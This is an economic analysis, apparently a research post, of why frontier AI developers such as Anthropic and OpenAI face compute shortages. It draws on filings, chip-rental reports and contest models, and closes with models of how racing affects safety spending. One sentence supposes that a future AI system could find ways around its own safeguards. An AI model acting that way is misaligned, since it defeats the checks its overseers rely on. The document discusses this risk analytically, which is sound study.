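Suppose a developer spends $40 billion a year on compute, about what Anthropic was spending at its third-quarter rate, with $12 billion going to serving customers and $28 billion to research. Now suppose it trains no new models, and the same customers keep asking the same questions. It no longer needs the $28 billion for research, and if efficiency improves threefold, it can serve its customers for $4 billion the next year. Its compute bill falls by $36 billion, or 90 percent. If it had instead grown as fast as Anthropic, it would have spent $160 billion.

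A real developer couldn't save quite this much. Some efficiency gains come from its own research into smaller and cheaper models, so it would have to keep some researchers at work or copy other companies' methods. It would also lose customers. A leading developer that stopped improving would lose 87 percent of its market share in a year, according to the formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to OpenRouter's sales.

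A developer that reinvests everything it saves through efficiency spends $40 billion again the next year, as firms do in the simplest contest. That explains why spending doesn't fall, but not why it quadruples to $160 billion. The other $120 billion has to come from customers or investors.

### Anthropic's accounts

The most useful figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, and from an amendment that added third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, cites the amendment's figures for compute and infrastructure costs, which were $9.9 billion in the third quarter and $18.8 billion in the first nine months. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.4 billion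 for the first quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute cost per dollar of revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | −$0.6 billion |

In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.72 on compute for every dollar of revenue. In the same months of 2026, it spent 57 cents, because its revenue grew 13-fold while its compute spending grew 4.3-fold. If competition had forced Anthropic to put every extra dollar into compute, this ratio would not have fallen so far.

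But Anthropic may have wanted more chips than it could get. When it found more in the third quarter, its compute bill rose by 78 percent, while its revenue rose by 47 percent. Anthropic blamed the quarter's $567 million operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute that it had bought under short-term commitments, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This was about half of its compute bill, and Anthropic said it cost "significantly more" than similar compute under contracts lasting several years. A 13 percent difference in price would have been enough to cause the whole loss.

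The operating loss makes Anthropic look poorer than it was. It included a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity, which used no cash that quarter. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge recorded because notes convertible into its shares had become more valuable (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Over the first nine months of the year, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

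The short-term purchases are good evidence of a high shadow price. Anthropic presumably wouldn't have paid extra for those chips unless each was worth at least what it paid. So in the third quarter, one more chip was worth more to Anthropic than the price in its long-term contracts.

### Paying for compute until 2045

By early November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It owes $69.8 billion of this in the twelve months after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion before 2031, according to Sacra. Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, which would bring the total to over $1 trillion.

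The payments Anthropic owes before 2031 average about $105 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, its revenue would be about $68 billion a year, so it has to keep growing to pay for what it has ordered. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. At the end of September, the company had contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue.

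These commitments would also keep Anthropic from getting most of the saving in the earlier example. If it stopped training new models, it would still owe money for the chips, unless it could rent them to someone else. A developer that wanted to be able to slow down later would have a reason to pay more for short-term compute. Anthropic is instead building up Anthropic Direct, a set of dedicated data centres leased from partners, which it expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

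### OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers

OpenAI spends more than Anthropic. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as it did in the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 by the end of that year, its capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year.

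Google's AI spending is harder to isolate. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, Google owns an enormous number of chips but uses only some of them for its frontier models, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google also designs its own chips, TPUs, which can make its models cheaper to run.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, up from $114.5 billion in the filing a week earlier. Google may gain more than it loses by selling compute to a rival, because it earns money from the sale and owns part of Anthropic. The sale would be foolish if compute were valuable only for staying ahead of rivals. Anthropic has warned investors that Google, Amazon and Microsoft, rivals it depends on for compute, could "prioritize their own compute needs".

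Chinese developers spend far less on compute than the leading companies. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2025 and $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent less than a tenth as much as Anthropic in 2025, probably under $1 billion. They are short of compute compared with Anthropic, which is itself short compared with OpenAI. A company can evidently stay in business with a small fraction of the leaders' compute, but it may not be able to stay at the frontier.

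### Why compute ran short

Customers noticed the shortage when they ran into usage limits. Whizy Kim's *The great compute crunch* (2026) describes heavy users who reached their limits after a few prompts and rearranged their workdays around peak hours and when their allowances reset.

Demand had grown very fast. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Much of Anthropic's growth came from existing customers, who by the end of September were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

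Anthropic seems not to have expected this. Kim cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion in 2026 on training and running their models. If OpenAI's share was the $50 billion that Brockman gave, Anthropic planned to spend roughly $15 billion, but it had spent $18.8 billion by the end of September. The comparison is rough because the two companies may have counted costs differently, but such an underestimate would explain why Anthropic had to buy so much compute at short notice.

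Anthropic's caution about overbuying also contributed to the shortage. In February 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic was "spending somewhat less than some of the other players", as quoted in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

Supply couldn't catch up quickly. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than either company's spending. In 2025, chipmakers had trouble getting enough high-speed memory and capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, according to Epoch AI. Production can sometimes jump, as when the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But the chips can't be used until there is a building with enough electricity to run them.

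Suitable buildings take longer to obtain. Hutcheson points out that a data centre needs not only land but also a large power connection, permits, equipment and experienced builders. Anthropic arranged for several companies to provide new data centres at five sites, partly so that the companies could build at the same time. Some of the other capacity it has ordered will become available only between 2028 and 2031. The largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, but Axios notes that part of this was for leases and power contracts that would provide compute only later.

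Rivalry made the shortage worse for each company, since each had to bid against the other for the available chips. It may also have affected how much they ordered. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote to investors that its computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic. About a week later Anthropic announced that it would spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Companies don't usually negotiate a contract of this size in a week, and Anthropic had plenty of customers waiting for the capacity, so the deal may not have been a response to OpenAI, despite the timing.

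To separate the effects of rivalry from those of demand, suppose OpenAI and Anthropic had merged in April 2026. The merged company would have had both companies' chips and customers. If it had kept research at the same level, it would have been about as short of compute for its customers as the two companies were before. But it would no longer have needed two groups of researchers training competing models, so it could have moved many of their chips to serving customers. Demand and slow construction therefore explain why developers had too few chips for everything they wanted to do, and rivalry helps explain why they used so many of those chips for research.

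### Money

Anthropic had much less trouble finding money. In November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American data centres and chips. Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with this plan. Lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for TPUs. A separate company borrows this money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money from the chips. Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into use, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

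Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5 percent interest. The largest protected part, $24 billion, carries 5.75 percent interest. If Anthropic had paid 8.5 percent on that part too, it would have owed another $660 million a year, about 1 percent of its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic could have afforded that, but lenders might not have offered as much money without Broadcom's promise.

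Another $15.2 billion of loans pays for the five data centres, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if the company renting the buildings stops paying. Anthropic therefore gets some of its credit with a rival's help. A smaller developer without such a backer might lack money more than anything else.

Anthropic also raised $65 billion by selling shares to private investors in May 2026, partly to "expand compute to meet growing demand" (Anthropic, 2026). In November it sold shares to the public for the first time. Some of the shares on offer belonged to existing shareholders, and Anthropic told investors it would receive no money from those.

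Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that before the public sale Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors. By the end of September it could draw on $146.6 billion, including a credit line. That is about twice its commitments for the following year, without counting any revenue.

Anthropic could use some of the money to buy more short-term compute, and it will need much of it for commitments that fall due later. But it could still have spent another $1 billion on work that needed people rather than chips, such as outside safety testing, without cancelling any orders for compute.

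### Researchers

Compute costs Anthropic far more than its staff do. In the third quarter, compute made up 56 percent of its $17.5 billion in operating expenses. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* couldn't separate staff pay from Anthropic's other costs, but the filing gives enough information to estimate the cost of the shares it gives to staff. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15 percent of revenue, excludes those shares and the donation charge. Its operating loss was $0.6 billion, so the excluded costs came to about $3.1 billion. The donation charge was $2.0 billion, which leaves roughly $1.1 billion for staff shares, about a ninth of the cost of compute.

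These shares can make it expensive to hire someone away, because a rival would have to make up for any that the employee would lose by leaving. In February 2026, Anthropic let employees sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at about $350 billion. By the end of May, private investors valued it at $965 billion, so any shares an employee had kept would have more than doubled in value.

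The shortage of experienced researchers comes mostly from rivalry, since they are a positional good in Hirsch's sense. AI might relieve the shortage by doing more of their work, but this would increase the demand for compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about once a month, measured by what outside customers would pay for it. Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If agents can do useful research, a developer that can't hire another hundred people can run thousands of agents instead, provided it has the chips.

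### Time between releases

Developers have little time before a rival responds to a new product. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. OpenAI released a coding agent that April and a second, cloud-based one in May. Developers also replace their own models quickly. Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 5 in mid-August 2026, and by November it had moved on to Opus 5.5.

A disappointing model can slow a developer's growth in such a market. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because customers disliked several of its Opus models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Some people also blamed the summer, when customers may use less AI. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is some evidence of pressure from rivals, but the reduction was small compared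 with the $5.4 billion by which revenue grew.

AI developers are short of time almost entirely because they have rivals. A company with no competitors could test a new model for another month while its customers kept using the old one, and would only have to wait longer for any extra revenue. Unlike a shortage of compute, a shortage of time won't end when builders finish more data centres.

### Choosing to be short of compute

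Most of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, as Downing reported. Less than $3 billion went to serving customers, who paid Anthropic $16.3 billion.

Suppose that out of every 100 chips, a developer uses 30 for customers, 60 for research and 10 for other things. If it moved 15 chips from research to customers, it could serve 50% more customers and still have three quarters of its research compute. OpenAI did something like this in March 2025, when its image generator became unexpectedly popular. A developer that limits customers' use instead of moving chips has decided that the research is worth more than the extra sales.

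An AI developer can't always move chips easily between training and inference, because some chips suit training better and a model may not run well on every kind of chip. Anthropic has spent years building software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can probably move chips more freely than most companies.

Anthropic treats research as necessary for its survival. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's main plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A company without rivals might also want this, since better AI would still be valuable, but it could move more slowly. If AI agents can turn almost any amount of compute into useful research, developers could remain short of chips even after they had enough to serve every customer.

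So when a developer with these priorities reports a shortage, the shortage is partly a result of how it has chosen to use its chips. It could move compute to safety work from research on making models more capable, without waiting for a new data centre or turning customers away. In the example, moving 5 of the 60 research chips to safety would cut capability research by about 8 percent. In the basic contest model, that would reduce the developer's chance of beating an equal rival by only about 2 percentage points.

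## What could end the scarcity

The scarcity would end only if the rivalry weakened or compute became plentiful. One developer could pull far ahead, some could merge or give up, customers could stop paying for better models, or the industry could build more chips than it can use. A developer moving some of its chips to safety work would not end the scarcity, because it would still have the same rivals.

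These changes would help different companies, but scarcity ends for the whole industry only if every remaining developer gains spare resources and keeps them. A few developers could also end up with plenty because the others have failed, but that possibility doesn't help a company decide how careful to be while the competition is still close.

### One developer pulls far ahead

The economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled patent races in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). Two firms work through a series of steps towards an invention, and the first to finish wins the prize. A firm that makes more effort tends to complete its next step sooner. In the model, firms try hardest when they are level. When one gets ahead, both ease off, although the leader still works harder than the follower.

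We can see why by repeating the basic contest in rounds. Suppose the first of two firms to win two rounds gets a prize of 100. If each has won one, the next round decides the prize, and each spends 25. But if one firm leads 1–0, the follower gets nothing unless it wins the next two rounds, so it spends only 4.7 on the first of them. Because the follower spends so little, the leader can spend just 14.1 and still have a three-in-four chance of winning the round. In a race to three, a firm that leads 2–0 spends only 1.4 on the next round, and its rival spends almost nothing.

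The leader has plenty of money, but it could still lose much of its expected profit by pausing. At 1–0 in the race to two, it expects a profit of 67.2. If it sat out the next round, its rival would draw level at 1–1 and the leader's expected profit would fall to 25. At 2–0 in the race to three, sitting out a round would only reduce its expected profit from 97.1 to 67.2. So a developer with a small lead can hire more safety researchers much more easily than it can accept a long delay.

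In practice, leaders don't always ease off and followers don't always give up. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that among makers of computer disk drives, the firms behind the leader were the most likely to improve their products. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) estimated that Intel would have improved its processors about 4 percent faster without its main rival, AMD. Processors last for years, so Intel had to make new ones good enough to persuade customers to replace those it had already sold them. An AI developer has less need to do this, because its customers pay again each time they use a model.

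Leads among AI developers have been short so far. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead of OpenAI. By the second quarter of 2026, most people considered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The race also has no obvious end, so a developer that is two steps ahead today has to keep advancing to keep its lead, whereas the winner of a patent race can stop.

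A developer's lead could last longer once AI does more of the research. Second Thoughts points out that the leading developers get the best coding agents before anyone else. When Anthropic first announced its Mythos model, for example, only its own engineers could use it freely, while outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity. If such agents speed up research enough, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. That would ease the shortage for one developer, but its rivals would have to either spend more to catch up or drop out.

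### Developers merge or leave

Training a leading model now costs billions of dollars. Only five companies had been able to spend that much by mid-2026, according to Second Thoughts, and three of them (Google, Meta and xAI) had got much less for their money than OpenAI and Anthropic. Google can pay for this from its other businesses, but a company without another source of income can't keep spending this much for long if it stays behind its competitors.

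In the contest model, when one of three firms leaves, each remaining firm's expected profit more than doubles. But each also spends slightly more on effort, because its effort now has a larger effect on its chance of winning. So an exit can give the remaining firms spare money without reducing their demand for compute.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, has partly shifted from developing its own AI to renting out computing power. It earns more than half its revenue by renting to Anthropic and Google, and Elon Musk has set aside some of its own AI projects, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, compares xAI to a property trust. Alderson thinks the deals probably reflected a real shortage of compute, SpaceX's skill at building data centres, and its wish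 to look good before selling shares to the public.

But SpaceX is still competing. It was training Grok 5 when it described the rentals to investors, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). It can also end the Anthropic agreements on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Because it could take back hundreds of thousands of chips within months, it still puts some pressure on other developers. An ordinary bankruptcy, with the chips sold to the surviving developers, would ease that pressure for longer.

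How much mergers would ease the scarcity depends on how many firms remain. The hard-disk industry shrank from more than a dozen makers in the 1990s to three. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2020) estimated that the incentive to innovate in that industry rose with the first few competitors and then levelled off. If AI is similar, going from five serious developers to three would relieve the survivors only slightly, and most of the change would come when the last two merged. Competition authorities would probably oppose that merger.

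Even a single surviving developer of closed models would lose market share to open-weight models if it stopped improving its own. The earlier estimates of how fast this would happen assume open-weight models keep improving at the same rate. Second Thoughts says they probably would not, because Chinese developers train on the output of American models and concentrate on skills that American models have already shown to be possible. It also estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind in ordinary use, further than benchmarks suggest. If these claims are right, a merged leader could slow down considerably before open-weight models caught up.

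### Better models stop winning customers

Competition over quality can end when buyers have as much as they want to pay for. Airliners are no faster than they were in the 1960s. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about half the usual time, but too few passengers would pay the fare, and it stopped flying in 2003. Aircraft makers no longer had to spend money making each model faster than the last.

Airlines didn't become rich as a result, because they went on competing over fares. Something similar could happen in AI. Translation customers already seem content with old models, while programmers quickly leave for better ones. A company that sold only translation wouldn't have to train a new model every few months, so it would need much less compute. But many companies can serve a good enough open-weight model, and they would push the price down towards the cost of running it, so the company might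 have spare chips but very little money.

In programming, customers still care a lot about small differences between models. Google's own engineers preferred Claude to Google's tools, and several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch, according to Second Thoughts in the first half of 2026. It also said that Chinese companies had offered AI at steep discounts without gaining much of the market. That fits programming better than simpler tasks, for which many buyers on OpenRouter chose cheaper models.

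Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the shortage of compute to last indefinitely. Patel argues that each new model can do many more useful tasks than the last, and that the number of useful tasks grows faster than the supply of chips (龙, *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*). Patel also estimates that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about 60-fold a year, a much faster decline than Gundlach and colleagues found.

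If the cost of existing tasks falls 60-fold, people have to do 60 times as many to keep the same chips equally busy. Few tasks can grow that fast for long, so Patel's forecast depends on a constant supply of new ones. New tasks have appeared quickly since coding agents became popular, but that covers only a few years, and they may not always appear faster than new chips.

AI developers could also keep racing after outside customers stopped noticing improvements in the models, because a developer that uses its own models for research wants better ones for itself. So this change among customers would probably ease the pressure on companies that sell finished products before it eased the pressure on a company that hoped to automate AI research.

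### Supply overshoots

American telecommunications companies built far too much capacity in the late 1990s. By 2001 they had laid about 39 million miles of optical fibre in the United States, but less than 3 percent of its capacity was in use, as Blumenstein (2001) reported in *How the Fiber Barons Plunged the Nation Into a Telecom Glut*. The price of bandwidth fell by about 90 percent over the next few years.

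The builders had expected demand to grow much faster. A popular claim was that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, which would mean growth of more than twelvefold a year. *Internet Growth* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) found that traffic was roughly doubling each year. Meanwhile, engineers had learned to send many colours of light through one strand of fibre, so each strand could carry far more data. These efficiency gains made the glut worse because demand didn't grow fast enough to use the added capacity.

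The unused share somewhat overstates the waste, because digging the trench is the expensive part and it made sense to lay spare strands while it was open. But the losses were real. Global Crossing had $22.4 billion of assets on its books when it went bankrupt in 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million. Many network builders didn't survive the crash, which greatly benefited internet companies that needed bandwidth.

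AI could follow the same path if demand for it also turned out to be growing more slowly than it seems. Suppose inference capacity kept growing about 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, but demand only doubled each year, as internet traffic did. If supply and demand started in balance, the world would be using about a third of its capacity after two years.

But a chip glut would probably be shorter than the fibre glut. Fibre can lie in the ground for decades, whereas AI chips become more outdated each year as newer ones arrive, so a surplus would shrink soon after companies stopped ordering. Chipmakers may also struggle to make enough chips for a long glut. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI would use most of the world's memory-chip production in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027. By around 2030, AI could be using most of the world's advanced chip factories, and the supply of AI chips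 could then grow only as fast as the industry built new factories.

Cheap chips wouldn't necessarily leave developers with spare resources, because in the simplest model of a contest, a saving that every firm shares leaves profits unchanged. A glut of chips would end usage limits for customers, but developers might use the extra chips to train larger models. Developers with long contracts would still owe the old prices, so they would have less money than rivals that had waited.

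### The chip-rental reports of November 2026

In late November, SemiAnalysis told clients that it saw signs of a wider fall in chip rents. Its main examples both involved SpaceX (Parekh 2026, *AI*). SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. It was also offering new tenants about 50,000 older H200 chips, whose lease Anthropic would not renew, at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate.

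Musk confirmed the price cut, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). He also said that the average rent SpaceX charges was rising because closely connected clusters for training large models had become more expensive, and that rents were falling only for customers using about 5,000 chips or fewer (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). SpaceX rents out these chips, so Musk benefits if people think they are scarce.

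The report about Anthropic is harder to confirm. Anthropic executives reportedly told financial analysts that the SpaceX agreements wouldn't last beyond the middle of 2027. Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably stay and wanted to rent much more (IT之家, *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*, 2026). A tenant can get a better price by threatening to leave, so neither company is a neutral source. Anthropic's share-offering documents show only that it will be free to leave. Either company can give 90 days' notice after January 2027 under one agreement and after March under the other (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026).

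Even if the report is accurate, the H200s are a small part of what Anthropic rents. At $5 an hour each, 50,000 chips cost about $180 million a month, or 6 percent of the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX from December. SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid an average of about $1.7 billion a month in the third quarter. So Anthropic could give up all the H200s and still pay SpaceX far more than it did that quarter.

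Even if it had no spare compute, Anthropic would also have a good reason to leave SpaceX, because its planned move to long-term capacity could save it a lot of money. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that a megawatt of AI computing capacity costs about $40 million a year on a contract of three to six months, but between $9.7 million and $18.7 million a year on a five-year contract. A developer that switched from short contracts to five-year ones could get at least twice as much compute for its money.

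The main difficulty with this plan is timing. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or buildings, or can be cancelled by one of the parties. Nearly all of that money falls due after September 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If some of those suppliers fail, Anthropic may have to keep renting from SpaceX. In October Musk predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among the smaller companies that rent out AI chips, because lenders had become unwilling to finance them.

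The evidence therefore suggests that Anthropic is changing suppliers and moving to newer chips, more than that it has spare compute. Spare compute would be a more likely explanation if Anthropic's total compute stopped growing or if it began renting chips to others. There is a hint of spare compute at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that chipmakers projected more chips than the company expected to use, according to EconoTimes. But chipmakers have many other customers, and a company can be short of chips this year while expecting to have enough later.

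In the wider market, rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's best chips fell by 30 to 40 percent within weeks, according to 财联社's summary of reporting by The Information. One cause was a new American rule that stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. This left more chips for American developers but made their Chinese rivals shorter of compute. More expensive loans and delays in building data centres also reduced demand for chips, so chips can pile up while computing power is still scarce.

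Rents for Nvidia's B200 chips had dropped about 9 percent from their November peak but were still 48 percent higher than in late August, according to figures in Parekh. Large clusters with fast connections remained hard to find in early December, even at a premium (EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026)). Small companies and academics are probably getting more relief than frontier developers, who need the large clusters. 2027 will be a larger test of whether new supply can end the scarcity, because the bank JPMorgan expects chipmakers to ship 23.3 million AI chips that year, up from 16.3 million in 2026.

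### When AI does the research

Ending one shortage can make another worse. In eighteenth-century Britain, spinning machines made yarn plentiful while people still wove cloth by hand. Weavers became scarce and earned unusually good pay until power looms replaced them. AI agents that can do research might similarly end the shortage of skilled researchers and make compute scarcer.

Suppose that a developer's research output is proportional to the square root of the product of its skilled labour and its compute. If AI agents quadruple the skilled labour, output doubles with the same number of chips. One more researcher now adds half as much output, while one more chip adds twice as much, so the shadow price of compute has doubled even though the developer has become more productive. This example ignores the chips that the agents themselves need to run on.

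The investor Gavin Baker makes a similar argument about training costs, reported in 金融界's *海量实验与AI自我迭代推高训练开支，马斯克称大型GPU集群租金高得几乎过分* (2026). Most of the compute goes to experiments that test possible changes to a model, so bills would keep rising even if the final training run cost almost nothing. Once AI systems propose their own changes, developers will have far more experiments to run. Baker also pointed to recent results from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose unreleased models were still improving rapidly with more training. The results suggest that more compute still makes models more capable, but they don't show how much customers would pay for the improvement.

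How much scarcer compute becomes depends on how easily research labour can replace it. For example, a very good researcher might need one experiment where a weaker one needs ten. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from leading developers. In one version of their model, labour and compute replaced each other easily. In another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they hardly replaced each other at all. If the first version is right, agents could make rapid progress on a fixed number of chips, and the value of an extra chip would rise less than in the example. If the second is right, developers would have almost unlimited researchers but not enough chips for their experiments.

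AI could eventually ease the shortage of compute as well, by designing better chips or by controlling robots that build data centres. But a developer can start thousands of extra agents as soon as it has chips for them, while a new chip factory takes years to build. For at least that long, more capable agents would probably give developers more ideas than they have chips to test.

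## How scarcity affects spending on safety

A developer that has more experiments than its chips can run must take compute from other work to do more safety research. If each extra chip-hour would earn it $5 from customers, as in the earlier example, a safety test that needs a million chip-hours costs $5 million in lost sales, even if the rent on those chips is only $2 million. If the developer took the chips from capability research instead, it would lose ground to its rivals because its next model would be later or worse.

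Researchers use the term *safety tax* for the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. For example, a filter against dangerous requests reduces performance if it also blocks some harmless ones. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is an early model of how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI, and a team can go faster by taking less care. The more a team would gain by finishing first, the less care it is willing to take.

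### Cheaper compute can raise or lower safety

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) found that cheaper compute makes developers more careful only under certain conditions, even though it lets them afford more of everything. In the paper's model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the prize is its share of the developers' total performance, as in the basic contest. If any developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize.

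Suppose a developer uses *x* units of compute for performance and *y* units for safety. Its performance *p* and safety *s* are

*p = B·x^β*

*s = A·y^α / p^θ*

Safety, *s*, is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so an *s* of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance of no disaster. *A* and *B* are constants. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

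When the developers are alike, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely if *θ* is below *α/β*, because the extra safety work then lowers the risk more than the extra performance raises it. If *θ* is above *α/β*, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely.

For example, let *α* and *β* both be 0.5, which puts the dividing line at a *θ* of 1. Two developers each have safety odds of 4 to 1, so there is a 64 percent chance that neither causes a disaster. Compute then becomes so cheap that both quadruple the amount they use for performance and the amount they use for safety. Their performance doubles. If *θ* is 0.5, their odds improve to 5.7 to 1, and the chance that neither causes a disaster rises to 72 percent. If *θ* is 1.5, their odds worsen to 2.8 to 1, and that chance falls to 55 percent.

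In the second case, each developer would need eight times as much safety compute to keep its odds at 4 to 1. A developer that had used 5 percent of its compute for safety would now have to use 9.5 percent. It could therefore quadruple its safety compute, keeping safety's share constant, and still become more dangerous.

This example assumes that developers don't change how they divide their compute. When Jensen and colleagues let developers choose the split, they found the same dividing line in every case they tested, though they didn't prove it mathematically. Estimating *θ* for real AI systems is much harder. Jensen and colleagues mention evidence from 2022 that helpful and harmless chatbots improved at similar rates as models got larger, which is somewhat encouraging. But a future system that can find ways around its safeguards might be much harder to make safe than a chatbot.

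They also looked at what happens when only one developer gets cheaper compute. With a large enough subsidy, that developer can win easily and spend heavily on safety, so the chance of a disaster falls towards zero. A big lead gave a firm the same kind of relief in the patent-race model, and both results depend on the prize being fixed. But a small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even if it goes to the more cautious developer, because the rival may cut back on safety to keep up.

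### More firms and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when more firms split the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

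When there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, because losing to a rival can be worse. Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 20, and that otherwise the winner gains 10. The winner expects to lose 2, but a firm that lets someone else win expects to lose 8. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so.

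In this model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It can also make a catastrophe more likely, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the same critical level. So ending scarcity wouldn't necessarily make AI safer.

### A race with a shared risk

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to model a race between three developers. The race lasts for what Gan calls the *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a constant share of its compute to devote to capability research, gives 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

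Compute doubles every six months, and research goes twice as fast with four times the compute. Better models also speed up research, by a factor of ten by the end. If a developer gives *x* percent of its compute to capability research, its takeoff period lasts *T* months, where

*2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83·√(50/x)*

A developer that uses 50 percent of its chips for research takes 18 months, and one that uses 25 percent takes 22. Halving that share adds only four months because the slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

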